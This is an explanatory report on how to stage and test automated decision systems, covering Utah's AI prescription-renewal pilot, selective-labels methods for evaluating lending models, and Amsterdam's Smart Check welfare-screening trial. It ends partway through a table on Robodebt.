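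The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in 31%, or about 9% of all requests. A needless escalation does a patient little harm if a physician handles the request promptly. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would give the system more autonomy. The newly approved cases would probably be harder than the ones it already approves, and the earlier 91% would not apply to them.

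After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review. The review is an improvement, since Stanford Law School had reported in March that none was planned.

### The licensing board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. It also argued that each renewal lets a doctor reassess the patient and adjust the dose, notice side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without this review, patients may stay on poor treatment for months or years. Stanford Law School adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on their other health problems.

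This objection is hard to test with the pilot's data. A physician could correctly judge every renewal appropriate even if patients were seeing their doctors less often and some were developing diabetes that nobody noticed. Neither adjudication nor an agreement rate would reveal that harm, because no individual decision was wrong. The state would need to compare the later health of patients who used the system with that of similar patients who didn't.

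The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was approving every renewal. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates.

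The reply reasonably defends prior approval, but the board was mainly worried about what would come after it. Officials said Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase, but didn't say how they would measure it. They could then justify removing physicians by citing a clean record that the physicians had helped to produce.

The two sides have since formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon.

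### Renewals without a full medical record

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered the state's critics more fully in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026). The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still has an active prescription. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage it and record why patients decline.

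Its main argument was that the pilot should be compared with current practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills using only the dispensing history. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The office also cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

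These are good reasons not to demand perfection. But the office concedes that there is little precise data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so nobody knows how safe the existing process is. It also concedes that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The rest of the argument is weaker. The office claimed that full records would add little safety because a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase, but that review is temporary. It also claimed that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list evidently included drugs for which laboratory results matter. The same memorandum recommends current laboratory values before longer-term renewals of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

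However, the office proposed these safeguards, and proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, while physicians were still approving every renewal. A first phase should leave time for this kind of correction. The office was responding to doctors and pharmacists who had read the drug list, rather than to errors in the pilot's data.

### Pass marks and smaller quotas

Other Utah pilots have clearer rules. Legion, another company whose system renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first threshold. The comparison is rough, because the systems handle different patients and may count agreement differently, but it shows that whether a system passes can depend on whether the state sets a threshold in advance.

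Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. A system with exactly four could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%, so passing doesn't prove 98% agreement. A pass mark based on agreement also gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object, and automation bias already makes reviewers less likely to object. The state could protect against this by planting wrong recommendations and requiring physicians to catch a minimum share of them.

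By October 2026, Utah had four such pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One of them, run by Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals and writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes its three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

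Nolla's quotas are smaller than Doctronic's, although starting a treatment usually requires more judgment than continuing one. The smaller quotas are defensible because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and patients can see whether their acne improves or their skin becomes irritated. After a hundred cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 3%, which may be acceptable for a mild rash but would be far too high for internal bleeding.

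Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed that Doctronic drop the disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to limit its liability for harm from the system's outputs and lets outside auditors receive data to check its results. Liability gives a company a reason to look for errors, but only if injured patients can discover that the system caused the injury.

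### Insulin pumps, where errors show within hours

Closed-loop insulin systems for type 1 diabetes already adjust doses many times a day without anyone's approval. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and an algorithm sets how much insulin a pump delivers. An overdose can kill, so the stakes are at least as high as for most prescription renewals.

Manufacturers still gave these systems more autonomy in steps. Early pumps could only pause insulin when glucose fell too low. Later ones paused it when they predicted a low, and the ones after that raised and lowered the background dose automatically. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system that did this. Wearers still had to enter their meals, so the pump controlled only part of the dosing.

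Fast feedback makes automated insulin dosing easier to justify. Too much insulin usually lowers glucose within hours, and too little raises it, so the sensor can detect both errors. An alarm can warn the wearer of low glucose in time to eat some sugar. In a six-month randomized trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, people with a closed-loop system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%.

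The sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day for each wearer. These readings are far from independent, but a developer can still learn more about a dosing rule in a week than Doctronic can learn about a drug that slowly damages the kidneys. The main weakness is the sensor. If it reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin while the log looks normal. Similarly, a physician may approve a prescription renewal because the AI's interview left something out. A finger-prick test is a cheap, independent check on the sensor, and renewals need an equivalent, such as a blood test for a random sample of patients.

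### What US regulators require

US rules usually require less evidence than the Kenyan and Swedish trials provide. A 2026 analysis of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices found that researchers had tested only three for benefit to patients. Most such devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which rarely requires a trial of patient outcomes. The other 1,354 may still be useful, since some only make a scan faster or clearer. But FDA authorization is poor evidence that a system can safely act with less supervision.

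The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption therefore depends heavily on human review, which experiments with planted errors suggest is often unreliable.

The FDA can approve a plan for changes to an authorized device in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each update. These changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a manufacturer would normally need a new authorization to turn an advisory tool into one that acts alone.

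Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the FDA has authority over it because it directly affects medical decisions. The executives would not tell ABC News whether they had asked the agency for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves Utah's officials to decide when physicians can stop approving Doctronic's renewals in advance. The agreement they are working under set no minimum score for the system to reach.

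## How can a lender test a system when refused applicants leave no outcome?

Suppose a lender received 1,000 loan applications two years ago and approved 600, and 36 of those borrowers (6%) defaulted. The lender also ran a new model in shadow mode, and the model would have approved 600 applicants too, but not all the same ones.

| | Model would approve | Model would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lender approved | 500 people, 20 defaulted | 100 people, 16 defaulted |
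| Lender refused | 100 people, outcome unknown | 300 people, outcome unknown |

If all 100 people whom only the model would approve had repaid, the model's default rate would have been 20 in 600, or 3.3%. If all 100 had defaulted, it would have been 120 in 600, or 20%. The model does at least as well as the lender only if at most 16 of the 100 would have defaulted. This lack of outcomes for refused applicants is called the selective labels problem. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it, because even with a million applications in the same proportions, the range would still be 3.3% to 20%.

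A lender can easily miss this problem because it can still calculate a default rate for the model. Among the people with known outcomes, the model would have approved 500, and only 4% of those defaulted. That looks better than 6%, but it leaves out the 100 refused applicants the model would have approved. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that tested its model only on people it had approved. The test predicted that about 1.4% of newly approved applicants would default, but the true figure was 21%.

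A refused applicant who would have repaid leaves no record of the mistake. The lender and the model both refused 300 people. If 200 of them would have repaid, neither default rate would be any higher, and few applicants contest a refusal.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have done

Lenders often use reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) lists three versions. A lender can extend its predictions to refused applicants, give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them, or add the refused applicants to the data with guessed outcomes. If approved applicants with the same recorded data as the disputed 100 defaulted 10% of the time, reject inference would predict 10 defaults among the 100, which would put the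 model's default rate at 5%.

This works only if the recorded data cover everything that influenced both the lender's decision and repayment. Suppose Joan, the cleaner from the benefits example, applies for a loan. A loan officer phones her employer, learns that her hours are about to be cut, and refuses her. On file she looks like other cleaners who got loans, but she is a worse risk. If officers often act on such information, reject inference will overestimate how many of the people they refused would have repaid. The assumption is safer for a lender that always follows the same scorecard.

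Even then, the lender may never have approved anyone similar. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) studied 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. Of these, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, and none of those led to a loan. Any prediction about those applicants has to come from people with better scores.

Researchers usually test reject inference on approved applicants, even though its purpose is to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues had much better data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

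The researchers trained models using different ways of handling the refused applicants and tested each one on the random sample. The table shows the share of bad loans among those each model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all default | 31.4% |
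| Label them by credit bureau score | 25.1% |
| Label them with a model's predictions and a fixed cut-off | 24.6% |
| Do the same by score band, assuming higher risk (parceling) | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Label only a carefully chosen subset | 22.1% |

Most of these methods did no better than ignoring the refused applicants. The last one is the researchers' own, and even they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential. Assuming that every refused applicant would default did worst, probably because it trains the model to copy the lender's past refusals.

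Guessing refused applicants' outcomes helped more with testing a model than with building one. Kozodoi and colleagues used an existing scorecard to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, then drew an outcome at random according to that chance. They tested the new model on approved and refused applicants together, and averaged the results over many draws. Their estimates of the model's AUC were typically off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they ignored refused applicants. A lender without a random sample could use the same method, but couldn't check whether it had worked.

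Some developers treat past refusals as correct rather than estimate whether the applicants would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia, which its developers ran on 264 refused applicants. The scorecard rated most of them as risky, and the developers took this as validation. But it only shows that the scorecard's ratings mostly match the underwriters' decisions, because nobody knows how many of the 264 businesses would have repaid.

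### Comparing lenient and strict loan officers

When several people make the decisions, a lender can test a system by using the fact that some are stricter than others. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call their version of this method contraction. Their main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return.

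Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 applications at random to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 800, and 80 of those borrowers default. The strict officer approves 600, and 36 default. To test the model, the lender takes the lenient officer's 800 approvals and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. If 30 of the remaining 600 borrowers defaulted, the model's default rate is 5%, compared with the strict officer's 6%. The comparison is fair because the applications were assigned at random, and the outcomes are all known because all 600 people received loans.

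Contraction can't test a model that would approve more than 80% of applicants, because no officer was that lenient. It also ignores the 200 people whom the lenient officer refused. If the model would have approved some of them, the 5% reflects the officer's decisions as well as the model's. The method fails if the lender sends difficult applications to senior staff. It also can't be used by a lender that applies one automated rule to everyone, because that lender has no lenient officer whose decisions it could use.

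Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when repayment data on loans approved by different officers can be used to calculate a model's error rate among all applicants. For an exact answer, the increase in an applicant's chance of approval from getting a lenient officer must also be unrelated to any facts missing from the data that predict repayment. This condition fails if the lenient officer is lenient mainly towards people who sound reliable on the phone, and those people repay more often.

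Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most uses, so they also calculate a range. The two officers above can illustrate a simple version. Based on the lenient officer's records, the default rate among all applicants is between 8%, if none of the 200 refused people would have defaulted, and 28%, if all of them would have. The strict officer's records give a range of 3.6% to 43.6%. Both groups came from the same pool, so apart from chance variation, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which means it is between 8% and 28%.

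### Limiting how wrong the guess can be

Mansouri's method lies between trusting reject inference and assuming nothing. The lender chooses a number, Γ, that limits how far the odds of default can differ between refused and approved applicants with the same recorded data. If the approved ones default at rate *p*, the rate for the refused ones lies between

*p* / [*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)] and Γ*p* / [1 − *p* + Γ*p*].

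The next table applies this to the 100 disputed applicants, with *p* at 10%.

| Limit on the difference in odds (Γ) | Defaults among the 100 | Model's default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 10 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 7 to 14 | 4.5% to 5.7% |
| 2 | 5 to 18 | 4.2% to 6.4% |
| 3 | 4 to 25 | 3.9% to 7.5% |
| No limit | 0 to 100 | 3.3% to 20% |

The model is sure to match the lender's 6% as long as Γ is no more than about 1.7. The lender can ask its loan officers whether they knew anything that would raise the odds of default by more than 70%. This question is more useful than whether reject inference is correct, but the lender can't answer it from its existing data.

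Mansouri tested how much Γ matters by taking LendingClub loans with known outcomes and hiding more than half of the outcomes, in a way that depended on whether the borrower had repaid. The method then ranked models by their average error on their worst predictions. With Γ at 1, it ranked all 120 pairs of models and got 16 wrong. With Γ at 3, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly on the worst 5% of predictions and left the other 23 undecided. Mansouri knew that 3 was the right limit because the hiding process used it, but a real lender has to justify its own figure.

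The choice of applicants can also change which model looks best. Of three models tested on LendingClub's approved borrowers, one had the smallest errors on its worst 5% of predictions. The same model came last when Mansouri included estimates for refused applicants. Those estimates depend heavily on extrapolation to people with scores below 660, so they are weak evidence about which model is best, but they do show that a ranking based on approved borrowers can be fragile.

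Outside statistics can sometimes narrow the range. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied breast cancer among younger British women. About half of the women had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those tested. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% among all the women, so the rate among the untested was about 1%. A lender has no national statistic for how its refused applicants would have repaid, but it can find out by lending to some of them.

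### Approving some refusals at random

The lender in the example most needs to know about the applicants the model would approve but the lender would refuse. It could approve a random sample of them and wait to see how many default. If their true default rate is 10%, about 260 loans would give the lender an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 16%, above which the model would do worse than the lender.

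Random approval can also reveal wrongful refusals. Suppose the lender and the model would both refuse the same 300 people, but the lender approves 30 of them at random and 20 repay. Each person in the sample stands for ten, so about 200 of the 300 would have repaid. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 140 to 250, but the lender still knows far more than it did before. The lender never has to refuse anyone at random, because it already sees whether approved applicants repay.

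Monedo's random sample gives a rough idea of how many good borrowers a lender can turn away. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, the company had historically accepted 20–40% of applications. If the random sample represents all applicants, between 73% and 84% of those refused would have gone bad. The other 16–27% would have repaid. (The study's data contain more accepted than refused applications, so they can't include all of the refusals.)

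The cost depends mostly on the size of the loans. Kozodoi and colleagues calculate profit using a typical small loan of $375 with 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, a loan with a 66% chance of going bad loses about $80 on average, or roughly $158,000 for 1,967 loans. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for Monedo, since its ordinary loans would also lose about $21 each on these assumptions. If 26 of the 260 test borrowers default, they owe less than $10,000 in principal if the loans are $375 each, but $520,000 if they are $20,000 car loans.

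A lender can save money by choosing which outcomes to collect. In one of Mansouri's experiments with hidden outcomes, revealing the most informative 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty they had caused, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. But those borrowers had already repaid or defaulted, so Mansouri only had to uncover the results. To learn whether a refused applicant would repay, the lender has to make the loan. It should also choose applicants at random within the groups it targets. Otherwise staff may pick the most promising people, whose outcomes wouldn't represent the rest of the group.

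Approving applicants at random may harm borrowers more than the lender. About two-thirds of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, which can mean late fees, calls from debt collectors and a damaged credit record. People who get loans at random may not know they are in an experiment, whereas patients in a drug trial give consent. The patients' doctors should also be unsure which treatment is better, but the lender has a score suggesting that the borrower will struggle to repay.

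But refusals also do harm. Some people approved at random will repay a loan they badly needed, and later applicants like them may find it easier to borrow. Ordinary lending isn't safe for borrowers either, since 39% of Monedo's normal loans went bad.

Random approval is easiest to defend close to the cut-off, where the lender is unsure whether to lend. The lender could limit the test to applicants whom the new model would approve and who pass a basic affordability check, tell them about the test, and keep the loans small. It could also waive late fees, though borrowers might then repay less promptly than on an ordinary loan. The main drawback of staying near the cut-off is that the lender learns nothing about applicants far below it, so the test may never reveal that the lender has wrongly excluded a whole group for years.

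### How lenders introduce a new model

Testing a challenger model on a small share of applicants limits the losses if the model is bad, but it can be slow. To detect a fall in the default rate from 6% to 5%, the lender needs about 8,100 loans from each model. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a month and the challenger decides 5% of them, approving about 30 loans a month, the test would take more than 22 years.

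It is much quicker to run both models on every applicant and experiment only where they disagree. The lender in the example sees about 100 people a month whom only the new model would approve. If the lender approves half of them at random, it will have its 260 loans in a little over five months. It doesn't need an experiment for the people whom only the existing model would approve, since it can keep lending to them and see who defaults.

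The lender then has to wait up to 24 months for defaults, so full results would take about two and a half years. Growth in lending can make early default rates misleadingly low. If 60 of a lender's 1,000 older loans have defaulted and it makes 3,000 loans this month using a new model, its overall default rate drops from 6% to 1.5%, even if the new loans later perform worse. Lenders should therefore compare loans of the same age.

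A cap on loan size limits losses while the lender waits to see who repays, but it also weakens the evidence, because someone who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000. Raising the cap is a separate increase in the model's autonomy, since it lets the model decide on loans of a size for which the lender has no outcomes yet.

Many lenders also use a referral band. The model approves applicants with good scores and refuses those with poor ones, and loan officers decide the cases in between. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how this can go wrong when officers simply accept the model's uncertain refusals or overrule its uncertain approvals. If officers overrule approvals more often for some groups, referral can discriminate more than the model would alone. Officers can also correct the model, for example when they know something useful about an applicant from a group on which it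 has little data.

Officers also get one-sided feedback, because only their mistaken approvals show up as defaults. A lender can correct for this by assigning referred cases to officers at random, which makes contraction possible, and by approving a small random share of the applicants the officers refuse.

Retraining doesn't remove the problem, because the lender tests each new model on the outcomes of applicants that earlier models approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this cycle. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the lender retrained its model over 500 rounds of applications. The default rate among the people it approved was still, on average, six percentage points higher than with a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

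An AI agent that handles applications could also drive applicants away before anyone makes a decision, so the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose the agent asks an applicant for a third set of bank statements, and the applicant gives up. The lender's records will show a withdrawal, which is neither a refusal nor a default. A lender testing such an agent should compare how often applicants withdraw with and without it, and have staff follow up with some of the applicants who withdrew.

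### What regulators require

US bank regulators loosened their rules on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

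The new guidance has sensible advice on staging. Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it. If they can't wait, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also consider further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. But the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

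The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. They let each bank choose its method, based partly on the data it has. A bank could therefore analyze its approved borrowers carefully without learning anything about the applicants it refused.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to request information about such systems. The agencies still expect banks to have controls for them, but for now a bank that wants an AI agent to underwrite loans has to design its own.

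Fair-lending rules give US lenders another reason to examine their refusals. A lender may notice that it refuses one group far more often than another, even though it can't tell which individual refusals were wrong. Under disparate-impact doctrine, a policy that has this effect without a good business reason can be illegal, even if the lender didn't intend it. Coston and colleagues developed a way to search for models that are about as accurate as the current one but have smaller gaps between groups. If such a model exists, the lender will struggle to justify the current one as a business need.

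In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments and, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), acknowledged that most opposed the rule. The rule also restricted special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders. These programmes extend credit to groups that lenders have underserved, so they could have produced repayment records for people whom lenders rarely approve.

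Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), so the rule may not survive. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reported that it was the second lawsuit against the changes. While the rule stands, lenders have less legal reason to look for wrongful refusals.

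Lenders that do check for unfairness can still be misled by selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing approved applicants cannot reveal unfairness among refused ones. For example, 6% of approved borrowers in each of two groups might default, while 20% of refused applicants in one group and 60% in the other would have repaid.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so developers must train and test them on data that are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Data on approved borrowers alone would probably not meet that standard for a system used to assess every applicant. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest.

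In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI systems in real markets with the regulator's support. For a lending model, such a test could quickly reveal technical faults, confusing explanations and large differences in who gets approved. But a six-month test would end before most defaults appeared, and it would produce no outcomes for applicants the model would refuse unless the lender approved some of them anyway.

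## What happened when public agencies staged automation or skipped the stages?

A public agency, unlike a lender, can usually find out whether a refusal was right by having an expert reread the file. Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications in stages and stopped because it was dissatisfied with the results. Australia, Michigan and the Dutch tax authority used automated systems to demand money from people without comparable tests, and hundreds of thousands of people were harmed.

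### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the first payment may be delayed. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

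The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it scores applications.

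Employees still decided every claim that Smart Check flagged. The tool's official description, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, lists three human steps after a flag. One employee checks whether the application really needs investigating, a second investigates, and a third makes the final decision. The most likely harm was therefore a needless investigation, which is less serious than a wrongful refusal but could still delay Joan's money until after her rent was due.

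The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run tests on the city's data. Lighthouse found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The data left out people who had never been investigated, much as a lender's data leaves out applicants it refused. The city admitted that the labels were also partly a matter of opinion.

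Training on so many problem cases can make a model greatly overestimate the chance of a problem. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but a score of 0.56 would mean a real chance of only about 9% if the training cases differed from ordinary applications only in how common problems were, at 50% instead of 7%. That difference makes the odds of a problem about 13 times higher in the training data. The true figure is uncertain, since caseworkers miss some problems too, but the city had good reason to check how many applications the model would flag.

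### A trial without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, but their findings had no consequences for the applicants, so this was close to a shadow phase with adjudication. Because staff reinvestigated only flagged applications, the trial could count needless flags but not problems that both the model and the caseworkers had missed. Focusing on needless flags was reasonable for a city mainly worried about harassing innocent people.

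In the trial, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

The city had also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

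Whether a model is biased can depend on how one measures bias. The table shows four measures for Smart Check's first version, using figures from Lighthouse.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
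| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the last, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalize wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted needless investigations to burden every group equally.

It could not have equalized everything. Let *b* be the share of a group that needs investigating, *w* the share of flags that are wrong, and *c* the share of real problems that the model catches. The share of innocent people whom the model flags is then

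[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*w* / (1 − *w*)] × *c*.

The figures in the table imply that *b* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Even if *w* and *c* had been the same for both groups, the model would have flagged innocent non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as often as innocent Dutch ones. Lighthouse treats this conflict as unavoidable whenever groups really differ in *b*. But the values of *b* came from investigators' labels. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the difference in *b* came from their bias, and the formula can't show how much.

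### Repairing the model

The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past cases of Western nationals who had needed investigating and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the other cases. The new model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The repair substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse under the second. The city did not notice this, because its bias analysis did not check whether applicants had children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), a simulation study, warns of such hidden side effects and advises comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

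The city's larger mistake was probably to go live too soon. Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center describes a second trial in which the repaired model screened new applications without consequences. The kidney model did get a second silent trial after its repair. In Amsterdam, the reweighting had closed the gap in one set of applications, but it might not have done so in the next. A second trial would also have shown with little effort whether the model flagged too many people, because counting flags doesn't require judging whether each one is correct.

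### The live pilot

Lighthouse reports that the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city describes it as starting in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

According to Lighthouse, investigations rose instead of falling, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The bias also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversed bias.

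A project summary on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

This disagreement is hard to settle because the city could no longer compare the model with the old screening on the same applications. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. Both could be true if staff checked the applications but nobody recorded which ones a caseworker would have flagged without the model. The city could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning half of the applications to the old process.

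The pilot was also too small to measure bias reliably. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 56 of the men (7%). If the rate for women were 22% higher, about 68 of them would have been wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. To detect such a difference reliably, the city would have needed about 4,700 applicants of each sex. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted 12 more months of testing, but at the pilot's pace that would have added at most about 6,400 applications, which still might not have been enough. It therefore seems fair to call the bias result inconclusive, though an inconclusive result doesn't support expanding the system.

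### Was the city right to stop?

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €535,000. The stages worked in an important sense, because the city found a serious bias before it could affect anyone and later stopped the pilot after screening only about 1,600 applications.

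Some people who worked on AI fairness were unhappy with the decision to stop. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people do. The city's official reason is open to this objection, because it said it could not rule out discrimination "with certainty", and no process could meet that condition, including the one it kept.

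A better reason to reject the model is that it was meant to reduce needless investigations but, according to Lighthouse, increased the number of investigations without finding problems more reliably. An agency doesn't need proof of discrimination to reject a tool that brings new risks and no clear benefit. But the city should also have addressed its caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times.

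In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. The city removed some variables in response, including age, but went ahead. Trials of accuracy or bias could not have resolved this objection, because it would apply even to a model that worked.

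Hans de Zwart, an adviser who opposed the project, suggested that the city instead look for people who qualify for welfare but don't apply. Amsterdam now has a tool slightly closer to that idea. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to identify qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and a staff member makes each final decision.

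### Three systems that pursued people for money

The table compares three earlier systems that did far more damage.

| | What changed | Official finding | Scale | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Software calculated welfare debts that staff used to check | Averaged income was not a lawful basis for a debt | Unlawful debts of about A$1.76 billion against 433,000 people | 2015 to November 2019; public complaints by December 2016 |
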